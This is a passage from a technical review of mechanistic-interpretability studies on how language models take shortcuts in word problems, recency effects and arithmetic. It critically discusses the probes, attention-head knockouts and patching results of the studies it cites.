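- In 105, they vary a quantity that has the same units as the answer but belongs to an unconnected system, such as the torque of a wrench in the next workshop.
- In 15, they state the relevant quantity itself in different units, such as 200 W, 0.2 kW or 200,000 mW.

The third kind fits the design poorly. A model asked for a power in watts can copy 200 W but has to convert 0.2 kW, so its confidence may change because the task has become harder.

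Mishra and colleagues define a family's sensitivity as the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$, relative to a fixed base prompt $x_{\text{base}}$:

$$S = \max_{j \neq \text{base}} \left[\log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{base}}) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\right].$$

They feed the tokens of the correct answer to the model and measure their probabilities, regardless of what the model would have written itself. A family counts as sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5 nats, meaning the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of at least 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probe.

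This measure detects changes in confidence that leave the answer unchanged, but $S$ can be high even if the model does not use the number systematically, because random variation also raises the largest of three differences. If the four log-probabilities varied independently around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, $S$ would average about 0.5. A sensitive family is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a model that changes its answer to match the user's.

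### Distractors that nearly equal the answer

Mishra and colleagues measured sensitivity on 140 of the families and kept the other 15 for a later test. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Both models were sensitive on only 25 families, so the effect depends on the combination of model and problem.

Irrelevant numbers had the largest effects on Qwen when they nearly equalled the answer. A distractor of 6.9 N·m beside a correct torque of 6.928 N·m gave a drop of 10.03 nats, and 1.6 Hz beside a correct frequency of 1.592 Hz gave a drop of 5.56. In another family, the answer was a force of 18 N and the irrelevant detail was the temperature of a wall. A drop of 2.30 nats came exactly when the temperature was 18 °C. But across 100 families, closeness to the answer hardly correlated with sensitivity (r = 0.07), so it seems to matter only in a few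 extreme cases.

One possible cause is contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced this term for the finding that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Switching off certain attention heads weakens the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found that these heads mostly differed between kinds of question, with some overlap.

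Entrainment could explain the torque result. If "6.9" in the prompt makes the model more likely to write 6.9 and stop there, less probability remains for the final digits of 6.928. Entrainment explains the temperature result less easily, because a tendency to repeat "18" should make the correct force more probable. The answer's format may be the cause there. If the benchmark scores the answer as "18.0 N", seeing "18" in the prompt could lower that answer's score by making "18 N" more likely. Measuring the drop separately for each token of the answer would test both explanations.

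In the torque and temperature families, Qwen also got every prompt wrong. It gave the torque as 13.86, 6.84, 8.0 and 8.0 N·m, and the probability of the correct string was only about $10^{-20}$ even in the base prompt. The drop of 10 nats is therefore for an answer that the model was already extremely unlikely to give. The kinetic-energy problem, although its drop is smaller, is a better example of an irrelevant detail interfering with a computation that the model can otherwise do.

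### One attention head in layer 16

To find where the distractor acts, Mishra and colleagues chose 20 strongly sensitive families in which the distractor has the same units as the answer. They switched off attention heads at the prompt positions and measured $S$ again. Their recovery score is the share of the original drop that disappears:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}.$$

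Switching off four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen's 28 layers (relative depth 0.57) gave a mean recovery of 1.870. Head 11 accounted for nearly all of this effect. Every combination that included it gave a recovery of at least 1.71, while combinations of the other three gave at most 0.24. The table shows the main results and controls.

| Intervention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
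| Four heads off, layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Head 11 off, layer 16 | 1.848 |
| Head 11 off, layer 15 | 0.540 |
| Head 11 off, layer 17 | −0.049 |
| Knockout at a random site (layer 10) | 0.374 |
| Activations from a stable family with a distractor | 0.590 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |
| Random changes of the same size, layer 16 | 0.021 |

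An ideal solver has $S = 0$, which corresponds to a recovery of 1. A recovery above 1 means that $S$ has become negative, so the correct answer is now less probable in the base prompt than in the others. For example, if the original drop was 4 nats, a recovery of 1.87 turns it into a rise of about 3.5 nats. The knockout has then reversed the model's dependence on the distractor and left it almost as large as before. Mishra and colleagues also report a mean of 0.969 after capping each family's recovery at 1, but with the cap, every reversal counts as a perfect repair.

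Knocking out head 11 removed more of the drop than random changes of the same size in all 20 families, and the random changes had almost no effect. The knockout also left accuracy on 40 other families about the same (70.0% before and 71.3% after), so it did not work by damaging the model in general. But a knockout at an unrelated site still removed 0.374 of the drop, which is a more realistic baseline for head 11 than the 0.021 from random changes.

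The result from the stable donor is harder to interpret. The researchers copied in activations from a family that contains a distractor but is not sensitive to it. They treat the resulting 0.590 as the nonspecific part of the effect and attribute the remaining 68% of head 11's recovery to sensitivity. However, if head 11 carries the distractor's influence, activations from a stable family should remove some of it, so 0.590 could also be a partial repair.

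The comparison between layers does not establish how wide the causal window is. Mishra and colleagues conclude that it is one layer wide, because head 11 has a much smaller effect in layers 15 and 17 than in layer 16. Heads with the same number in different layers are unrelated components, so the comparison shows only that two other heads matter less than head 11 of layer 16. One of those two still gave a recovery of 0.540. Only a sweep over all the heads in the neighbouring layers could establish the width.

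The four heads also affected results in problem families that were not used to choose them. Switching them off gave a recovery above 0.5 in all five families tested with an irrelevant quantity, such as a temperature, but in only one of five tested with a change of units. This supports treating the change of units as a different phenomenon. Head 11's effect was almost uncorrelated with how close the distractor was to the answer (r = −0.04), so this head probably does not explain the near matches in particular.

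Knockouts had no reliable effect in the other two models. In Llama, switching off several heads in layer 21 gave a mean recovery of 1.748, but the 95% interval ran from −3.461 to 6.653. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, a similar knockout in layer 44 of 64 gave a recovery of 0.086. The Llama result is too imprecise to show that the model lacks such heads. It is probably imprecise because Llama's drops were mostly smaller than Qwen's, which makes recovery erratic.

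### A probe and a simpler baseline

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from Qwen's internal state, before the model writes anything, whether a problem is sensitive. For each of the 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, they trained a linear probe on the other families and tested it on that one. The probe's input was the residual stream at the last prompt token, averaged over a family's four prompts.

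The best probe across the 28 layers tried, at layer 18 (relative depth 0.64), had an AUROC of 0.760 (interval 0.675 to 0.838). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sensitive family gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers did not adjust the interval for picking the best layer, so the true value is probably somewhat lower.

A much simpler classifier did almost as well as the probe, reaching 0.727. It was trained on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 runs from −0.074 to 0.141, which is too wide to tell which method is better. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of stable families, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive families and the entropy classifier missed 64.3%, so neither would reliably detect sensitive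 families by itself.

It is also unclear what the sensitivity probe detects. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen's answer is correct predicted sensitivity just as well (0.766), which suggests that both probes partly detect difficult problems. The sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of the score that the correctness probe could explain. Its most confident errors were on problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no number that nearly matched, so it seems to detect the type of problem better than the numerical coincidence itself.

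When the researchers held out whole domains of physics, such as thermodynamics, the probe's AUROC was 0.750. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.734, though they should normally give about 0.5. Until someone explains this high baseline, the probe's score is weak evidence for a signal that transfers between domains.

### Failures after harmless rewording

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, without adding irrelevant details. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and changed the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original problem but not the reworded version.

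| Model | All flips | After new names | After new number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded GSM8K problems more freely and checked carefully that the meaning stayed the same. Average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 77.8% to 71.4% in Llama-3-8B. Qwen got about 15% of these versions wrong, whereas Han and colleagues' flips alone make up 28.8% of all their pairs. Some of the flips may come from the test procedure, for example because the scoring program could not read an answer.

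For the first 60 flips from each model, Han and colleagues then patched states from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time, at the token positions where the prompts differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and 0 for Qwen.

The near-zero results are hard to accept as evidence about the models. If two prompts have the same length and differ in one name, replacing the state at that name before the first layer turns the reworded prompt into the original, which the model answered correctly. Patching the earliest layers should therefore succeed almost every time, even if later processing is widely spread. A result of 0 out of 60 suggests that something other than widely spread processing prevented the repair. For example, if the new name takes more tokens than the old one, every later token shifts position, and patching by position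 inserts states that belong to other words.

The researchers also zeroed the attention output or the MLP output of each layer, one layer at a time. In Qwen, this restored the correct answer in 24 of 60 cases for attention and 29 of 60 for MLPs. In Mistral, the figures were 27 and 21. A case counted as restored if zeroing the output of any single layer gave the right answer, so each failure had about 30 chances to be corrected. Some of these successes could be luck, since there was no matching test with random disturbances.

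From these results, Han and colleagues derive three types of failure:

- A failure is *localised* if patching repairs more than half of the cases.
- It is *distributed* if patching repairs fewer than a tenth and removing attention helps more often than removing MLPs.
- It is *entangled* if patching repairs fewer than a tenth and removing MLPs helps more often.

Llama is the only example of the first type, Mistral of the second and Qwen of the third. The distinction between the distributed and entangled types rests on differences of five or six cases out of 60, and the patching rates that separate both types from Llama have the problem just described.

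To test whether the types predict how easy a failure is to repair, Han and colleagues tried to correct all the flips. Their best method was to add a steering vector, the average difference between a model's states on original and reworded problems. It corrected 12.2% of flips in Llama (27 of 222), 7.2% in Qwen (14 of 195) and 5.2% in Mistral (16 of 305). Fine-tuning a few selected layers corrected 11.3%, 7.2% and 4.9% in the same three models. Editing Qwen's MLP weights made results slightly worse (−1.1%), and most of the edited samples gave malformed output.

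Llama was the easiest to repair, as predicted, but a random guess among the three models would have been right a third of the time. Llama's low repair rate is more informative. Patching in states from each problem's own original version had restored 72% of the sampled answers, but applying one average correction to all problems fixed only 12%. Knowing a layer where the right state would help is therefore not enough to repair the answers, because the right state differs from problem to problem.

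### Why Qwen looks localised in one study and not in the other

Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mishra and colleagues found that a single head seems to carry the effect of an irrelevant number, while Han and colleagues found no layer where they could repair the errors caused by rewording. Rewording changes names and numbers that belong to the problem, so it adds nothing irrelevant for a head to detect. Mishra and colleagues measured a continuous change in the probability of one fixed answer, using problem families they had selected for strong effects. Often this probability changed but Qwen's written answer did not. Han and colleagues counted a repair only if a wrong answer became right.

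Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast, because the two studies agree where their methods are similar. When Mishra and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream, recovery was only 0.032 at the distractor's position and 0.108 at the last prompt token. Qwen looks localised only when heads are switched off, and Han and colleagues never tested individual heads. Switching off head 11 on the reworded problems would show whether it matters there. Replacing head 11's output with the output it gives on the base prompt would show whether ordinary states can remove the sensitivity without reversing it.

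A third study gives a less precise but better supported location. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) inserted plausible but irrelevant clauses into word problems and let the models reason step by step. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, but only to 89.8% when they inserted a neutral sentence containing the same extra number. The number therefore explains less than a third of the loss, and the rest comes from a clause that seems to call for another operation.

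Qu and Gomes took problems that a model solved with the neutral sentence but not with the distracting clause, and copied the states of the whole problem text from the neutral run into the distracted run. In Llama, this restored the probability of the correct answer almost completely up to layer 22 of 80, but hardly at all by layer 36. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect disappeared between layers 23 and 31 of 48. A working patch should give near-complete recovery in early layers, which is missing from Han and colleagues' results for Qwen.

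By the end of this band, the model has already extracted what it needs from the problem text, so correcting the text comes too late. Qu and Gomes argue that the model plans which operations to perform in these layers. In Llama, they found 297 heads in these layers that promote or suppress a sentence about the distractor. Doubling the output of the 134 that suppress it corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, doubling the output of the equivalent heads corrected 26%, barely more than the 21% for random heads. For this larger Qwen model, there is good evidence that a range of layers is involved, but little that a particular set of heads could repair the error.

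That range is 0.48 to 0.65 in relative depth, and head 11 of the smaller Qwen model falls within it, at 0.57. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced how the smaller model solves simple problems with no distractor. It selects the operation around layers 18 to 20 and begins to calculate around layers 22 and 23. An irrelevant number that takes effect at layer 16 would therefore do so just before the model selects the operation, much as a user's opinion reaches the last position in Llama shortly before the answer forms.

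## Preferring what was said last

A detail can also mislead a model because of where it appears in the text. Researchers often say that language models have a recency bias, meaning they give the latest part of the input more weight than the task warrants. The term covers several findings, and only one is a shortcut.

Models rely heavily on recent words because predicting the next word requires it. After "She put the keys on the", the last few words show that a noun or an adjective should follow. Models also tend to make poor use of information in the middle of long inputs, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) notes that the size and shape of this effect vary with the model, the length of the input and the task. The effect can make a model miss the right answer without drawing it to any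 particular wrong one.

The shortcut overrides correct reasoning only when the model answers with the latest candidate and the task requires a different one. For example, if a prompt sets a variable to "alpha", then to "beta" and then to "gamma", "gamma" is the right answer to a question about the current value but the wrong answer to a question about the first.

### How much each position matters at each layer

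Rahimi and colleagues measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to the prediction of the next word. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. They moved the window along each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared once in each position. A high score for the last position therefore cannot come from the kind of word that usually appears there.

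Their measure, layer conductance, starts from an input whose word vectors are all zero and gradually turns it into the real input. At each step, it multiplies how fast the state at one layer and position is changing by how strongly the prediction responds to that change. Adding up the steps gives the contribution of position $s$ at layer $\ell$:

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

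Here $f$ is the logit of the next token, $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the state, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the zero input) to 1 (the real one). The researchers rescaled the scores to add up to 1 at each layer. The recency share is the sum of the scores for the last two of the ten positions.

If all positions mattered equally, this share would be 0.2. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and rose with depth in all four models, and in the final layer nearly everything came from the last word. The profiles hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the words of one story (correlations above 0.99). Windows of 50 words gave the same pattern on two of the texts.

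The recency share rises with depth largely because of the architecture. The prediction comes from the last position alone, so the share after the final layer has to be 1. In earlier layers, attention heads move information to the last position, and its conductance is then attributed to that position rather than to the words it came from. If a model predicted the next word using only the first word of the window, its recency share would still rise to 1.

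The results on scrambled text fit this explanation, because information must reach the last position whether or not the words make sense. The earliest layers, where little information has moved yet, better indicate how much the models depend on recent words, and they show only a moderate preference for them. Rahimi and colleagues did not measure wrong answers, so their results show where information sits at each depth but not whether a recent candidate ever displaces a correct one.

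### Copying the last number in a solution

Small models that write out their reasoning provide a clearer case of the latest candidate winning. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it on GSM8K word problems that they had solved correctly. Liu edited a written solution, gave it to the model as the start of its own reply, and let the model fill in only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. (The set of problems differs slightly between rows.)

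| Written solution | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct answer | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct answer | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Wrong numbers throughout | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No written solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

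Wrong numbers in the steps barely reduced accuracy as long as the text contained the correct answer. When a wrong number replaced that answer, correct steps barely helped. Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number more than 90% of the time, and Gemma did so 57% of the time.

Qwen's result after the cut is the most informative. Given the same steps, it solved 39.9% of problems when there was no final number to copy, compared with 7.6% when there was a wrong one. Qwen could therefore complete some of the calculations itself, but did not do so when there was a number to copy. Most of the problems needed only a single operation on the numbers in the last remaining sentence. Qwen got 45.1% of those right, and 22.5% of the others.

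In another experiment, Liu left the whole correct solution in place and added a sentence after it that gave a wrong answer, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen and Llama gave the wrong answer 87–95% of the time. Gemma did so only 12–19% of the time on the problems where it could reliably continue an unedited solution.

The wording around the number mattered as much as its position. When Liu added only the bare number, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. With "Note:" before the number, the rates were 21% and 34%. With "But wait, actually it should be", they rose to 77% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. So these models tend to copy the last number that the text presents as the answer, which is more specific than a preference for whatever came last.

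Copying a stated result is also the right way to finish a sound solution, and a reader could take "actually it should be 45" for a genuine correction. Copying is a shortcut when the steps contradict the stated result and the model could have worked out the correct result, as Qwen often could.

Liu also let the models write their own solutions. The final answer matched the last number in the reasoning 96–97% of the time overall, and 90–96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu attributes these errors to the same copying, but the numbers would also match if the model had miscalculated, written down the result and then reported it.

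Larger models copied the added number much less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct copied it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 4.5% and 32%, depending on how Liu chose the number. A version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 still copied it 71% of the time. Size therefore seems to have helped more than this kind of training, although Liu tested only one model trained this way.

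### Asking for the first value or the latest

Liu's solutions contain a result that the model should report. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, removed the arithmetic and tested whether models can select a value by its order. They assigned three values in turn to one key, with filler text between them, and asked for the first value. All the models they tested, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters, eventually failed as the filler grew longer.

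In a second task, the prompt gave one value to each of two keys and asked for the value of the first key. Between 65% and 100% of the errors were other words from the set of possible values, so even the wrong answers were mostly of the right kind. Karim and colleagues attribute many such errors to recency bias. Distance clearly mattered too, since Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right with 1,024 filler tokens, but 399 right when the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens.

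Other experiments found the opposite error. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could return the latest value of a key that had been updated many times in the prompt. Models often returned earlier values, and did so more often as the number of updates grew. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one, but they came from further back as updates increased.

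The two results are compatible. A model that confuses the order of the values can only err toward later ones when the correct answer is the first value, and toward earlier ones when it is the last. The same confusion therefore looks like a preference for recent text in one task and for old text in the other. Detecting a preference requires testing the same models on both tasks. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models this way, and in all of them, earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse.

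A model can also give an outdated value because of what it learned in training. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions about facts in a long text. The model answered all 26 questions correctly where the text contained only one version of the fact, but only 11 of the 74 where it also contained an outdated version. Given only the latest statement, the model answered 71 of those 74 correctly, so the rest of the text caused the errors. Without any text, it answered 19 of the 26 correctly and none of the 74. The updated facts therefore probably contradict its training data, and the model may have preferred the outdated ones because they agree with it.

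*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) found a preference for early text in six models, including GPT-4o and o3. The models were given up to 50 short sentences about a topic and asked to describe it. Their answers drew most on the first quarter of the sentences and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences changed this distribution by only about 5%, so the preference did not come from Wikipedia articles putting the main facts first.

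This is strong evidence against a general preference for recent text. But the sentences did not offer competing answers to one question, so the finding is about uneven use of the input. An account that followed the sentences in order and stopped before the end would produce the same distribution.

### When a user changes a request

The problem arises more naturally in conversations, since users often change their minds. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied such changes in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each case, a user gave one value, such as the part of town where they wanted a restaurant, and later replaced it with another.

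After the change, probes at the position where the user had stated the old value picked it out from the two candidates 87–90% of the time, and probes at the new value's position were right 89–94% of the time. The old value stays readable, as expected, because later tokens cannot alter the state at an earlier position. But at the position where the model is about to act, a probe for which of the two values was current did little better than chance (48–58%). In a related test with constructed dialogues, the larger models often chose the current value even where such a probe failed, so the information may exist in a form the probe cannot detect.

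Dokme and Heck also tested whether the old value still influenced the model. They took cases where a model had wrongly used the old value in a database query and blocked attention to where the user had stated that value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then used the new value in 17 of 28 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 47 of 121. Blocking attention to unrelated text instead corrected only 7–11% of cases. Blocking the old value broke only 2 of 692 correct queries in Qwen and 9 of 702 in Llama.

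These errors were uncommon, occurring after about 4% of the changes in Qwen and 14% in Llama. They are also the opposite of a recency error, because the models returned the older value when the latest one was correct. A correction that weakened the influence of recent text in general would probably make them more frequent.

### Rules that agree during training

A model that always gives the latest value may be following another rule. To show this, Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers (26 million parameters) on artificial documents. Each document stated an item's value between 3 and 16 times, replaced it once with a new value, and ended with a question about the current value. The correct answer was always both the latest value and the rarest. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate, but that doesn't show whether they chose the latest value or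 the rarest.

To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang replaced all but one copy of the old value with the new value. The new value was still the latest and correct, but the old value was now the rarer one. This edit should push a model that favours rare values towards the old value, and a model that favours repeated values towards the new one. A model that uses only the order should show no consistent shift.

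The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The researchers trained three models in each of 25 settings. In one setting, the edit pushed the first model towards the old value in 10% of documents, the second in 48% and the third in 98%. In 13 of the 25 settings, the three models differed by more than 30 percentage points. The training data did not favour either rule, so which one prevailed depended on chance in the training process.

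At first, many of the models used a cruder shortcut. They ignored the question and copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the answer could be at any of three distances, this rule was right a third of the time, and the models stayed near that accuracy for thousands of training steps. Then, quite suddenly, they learned to look up the item in the question. In this artificial task, further training removed the positional shortcut.

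Liao and Liang did not look for the layers responsible, but they retrained some of the models with 4 or 12 layers instead of 8. The rule a model followed changed about as much with its depth as with its random seed. A component that implements "take the latest value" in one network may therefore have no counterpart in another that performs equally well.

### Evidence on the layers

There is very little causal evidence on where in a network a preference for the latest candidate arises. The experiments on conversations do not show this, because Dokme and Heck read each model at one fixed layer, at a relative depth of about 0.71, and blocked attention in all layers at once.

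Liu comes closest, with tests of individual attention heads. He ranked the heads by how strongly they attend to the correct answer in the written solution when the model is about to give its own answer, then switched off the top-ranked ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top five heads are in layers 10 to 15 of 16 (relative depth 0.63 to 0.94). Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while zeroing five random heads had no effect. But when Liu replaced heads' outputs with their averages, Llama's accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points.

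The method of removing a head mattered even more in Gemma. Zeroing one head in layer 14 of 26 lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, but replacing its output with the average lowered it by only 0.5, so much of the first effect may come from the unusual state that zeroing creates. In Qwen, zeroing the top five heads changed nothing, and accuracy fell to 57% only after 17 heads were zeroed. Patching did not identify a particular depth either, since the most effective single head was in the first layer.

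In these ablations, the written solution ended with the correct answer, so a loss of accuracy shows only that the heads help to copy a number. Showing that they also suppress the calculation would require switching them off when the steps are correct but the final number is wrong. If Qwen's accuracy then rose from 8% towards the 40% it reached without a final number, the heads would be the place where copying overrides correct calculation.

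Karim and colleagues report that activation patching traces the errors in their tasks to late components. They also trained a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using trials of the two-key task where the model chose the wrong value. The probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance, so the state that produced the wrong answer still contained the correct value. However, each prompt assigned only two values, so the probe could have succeeded by finding the one the model didn't choose, even if nothing in the state marked it as correct.

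An effect found in the late layers is also hard to interpret, because those layers produce every answer. A control like Chen and colleagues' label-swapped run would help. It would keep the list of values the same and change only whether the question asks for the first or the last. Components that matter equally for both questions would be part of ordinary retrieval, while those that push the answer towards the last value in both cases would carry the recency bias.

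## Rules of thumb and algorithms in arithmetic and object tracking

In simple arithmetic, a model may reach the correct answer by combining many rules of thumb. These shortcuts may therefore not compete with correct reasoning, unlike the ones discussed so far, such as agreeing with the user or copying the last number.

Because 226 and 68 are both even, the answer to 226 − 68, which is 158, must also be even. A model that relied on this rule alone would be using a shortcut, because the rule leaves many candidates. But if a model combines enough such rules, they can leave only one candidate, and the combination then counts as competent computation. Removing the rules from such a model would remove its ability to subtract.

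### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers in the problems went up to 300, and every answer was a single token, so the model could not write out intermediate steps. It got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of integer divisions and 84% of multiplications.

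The researchers used activation patching to find the model's arithmetic circuit, the components that together produce the answer. The MLP in the first layer adds numerical properties to each number's vector, such as whether the number is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. For example, head 21 of layer 16 copies the first number, and head 13 of layer 15 copies the second. The MLPs in the second half of the network use this information to compute the answer.

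When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit. Because the circuit includes every MLP, this result mainly shows that the model needs few attention heads (six for most operations and 20 for multiplication). The 96% covers only problems that the model answers correctly.

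A linear probe could read the correct answer from the last position with high accuracy from layer 16 onward (relative depth 0.50). The researchers therefore looked more closely at the MLPs from that layer on. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n(x)\, v_n,$$

where $h_n(x)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the current state and $v_n$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one operation.

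Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 30 other numbers. Other neurons respond to a digit in a certain place, a remainder after division, the range of one of the two numbers, or two equal numbers.

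Their contributions add up in the residual stream. Suppose that three neurons each add 1 to the logits of the numbers they support:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Last digit is 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule supports more than one number, but 158 is the only number that all three support. With these made-up values, 158 would be only about 2.7 times as probable as each runner-up, so the model needs many such neurons to answer reliably. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together in no fixed order.

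They classified 91% of the top neurons for each operation as following at least one rule. To test a rule that covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts to which a neuron contributed most and checked whether the rule covered at least 60% of them. This test is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. For example, "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that responded at random would reach about 50%.

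The ablations are therefore better evidence. When the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. We would expect an incomplete loss if the remaining rules still supported the right answer.

In another test, for each problem, they zeroed neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they zeroed 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied.

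To see why the method fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems it got wrong, but together those neurons gave less support to the correct answer. The difference was small, so it explains the errors only weakly. If the explanation is right, the model fails in these cases because the correct answer gets too little support, not because something overrides it.

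The heuristics also don't seem to have replaced a better method the model learned earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already the main source of correct answers after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the earliest point when the model was good at arithmetic.

### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add in a more systematic way. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They approximate the state for a number $a$ as

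$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's states. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that completes a turn every $T$ numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

With such a representation, a model can add numbers by rotating. For example, to add 26 and 37 on the circle with $T = 10$, it adds 0.6 of a turn and 0.7 of a turn. The total, 1.3 turns, is the same position as 0.3, so the sum ends in 3. On the circle with $T = 100$, 0.26 and 0.37 add up to 0.63 of a turn, which corresponds to 63.

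To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix instead of the model's real state for the first number. In GPT-J, the real state raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34 and the helix by up to 7.21. A general-purpose compression of the state to the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. The general-purpose compression did better for integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the model's representation of numbers must have more structure than the helix captures.

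GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation. They suggest that the model uses trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but finding the sum on a helix shows only how the model represents the sum, which doesn't establish how the model calculated it. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

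The interpretability company Goodfire likewise describes a model that adds numbers on several circles in parallel, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's causal evidence comes from steering the model's state along these circles at many times their natural size. Such a large change can produce states that never occur in normal use, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from patching in a realistic state.

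### Digits, rough size and stages

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether a model calculates each digit of a sum separately. They identified MLP neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, then copied those neurons' activity from one problem to another. For example, they gave the model 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 (= 773). If the model calculates the units separately, it should answer 573, with only the last digit changed.

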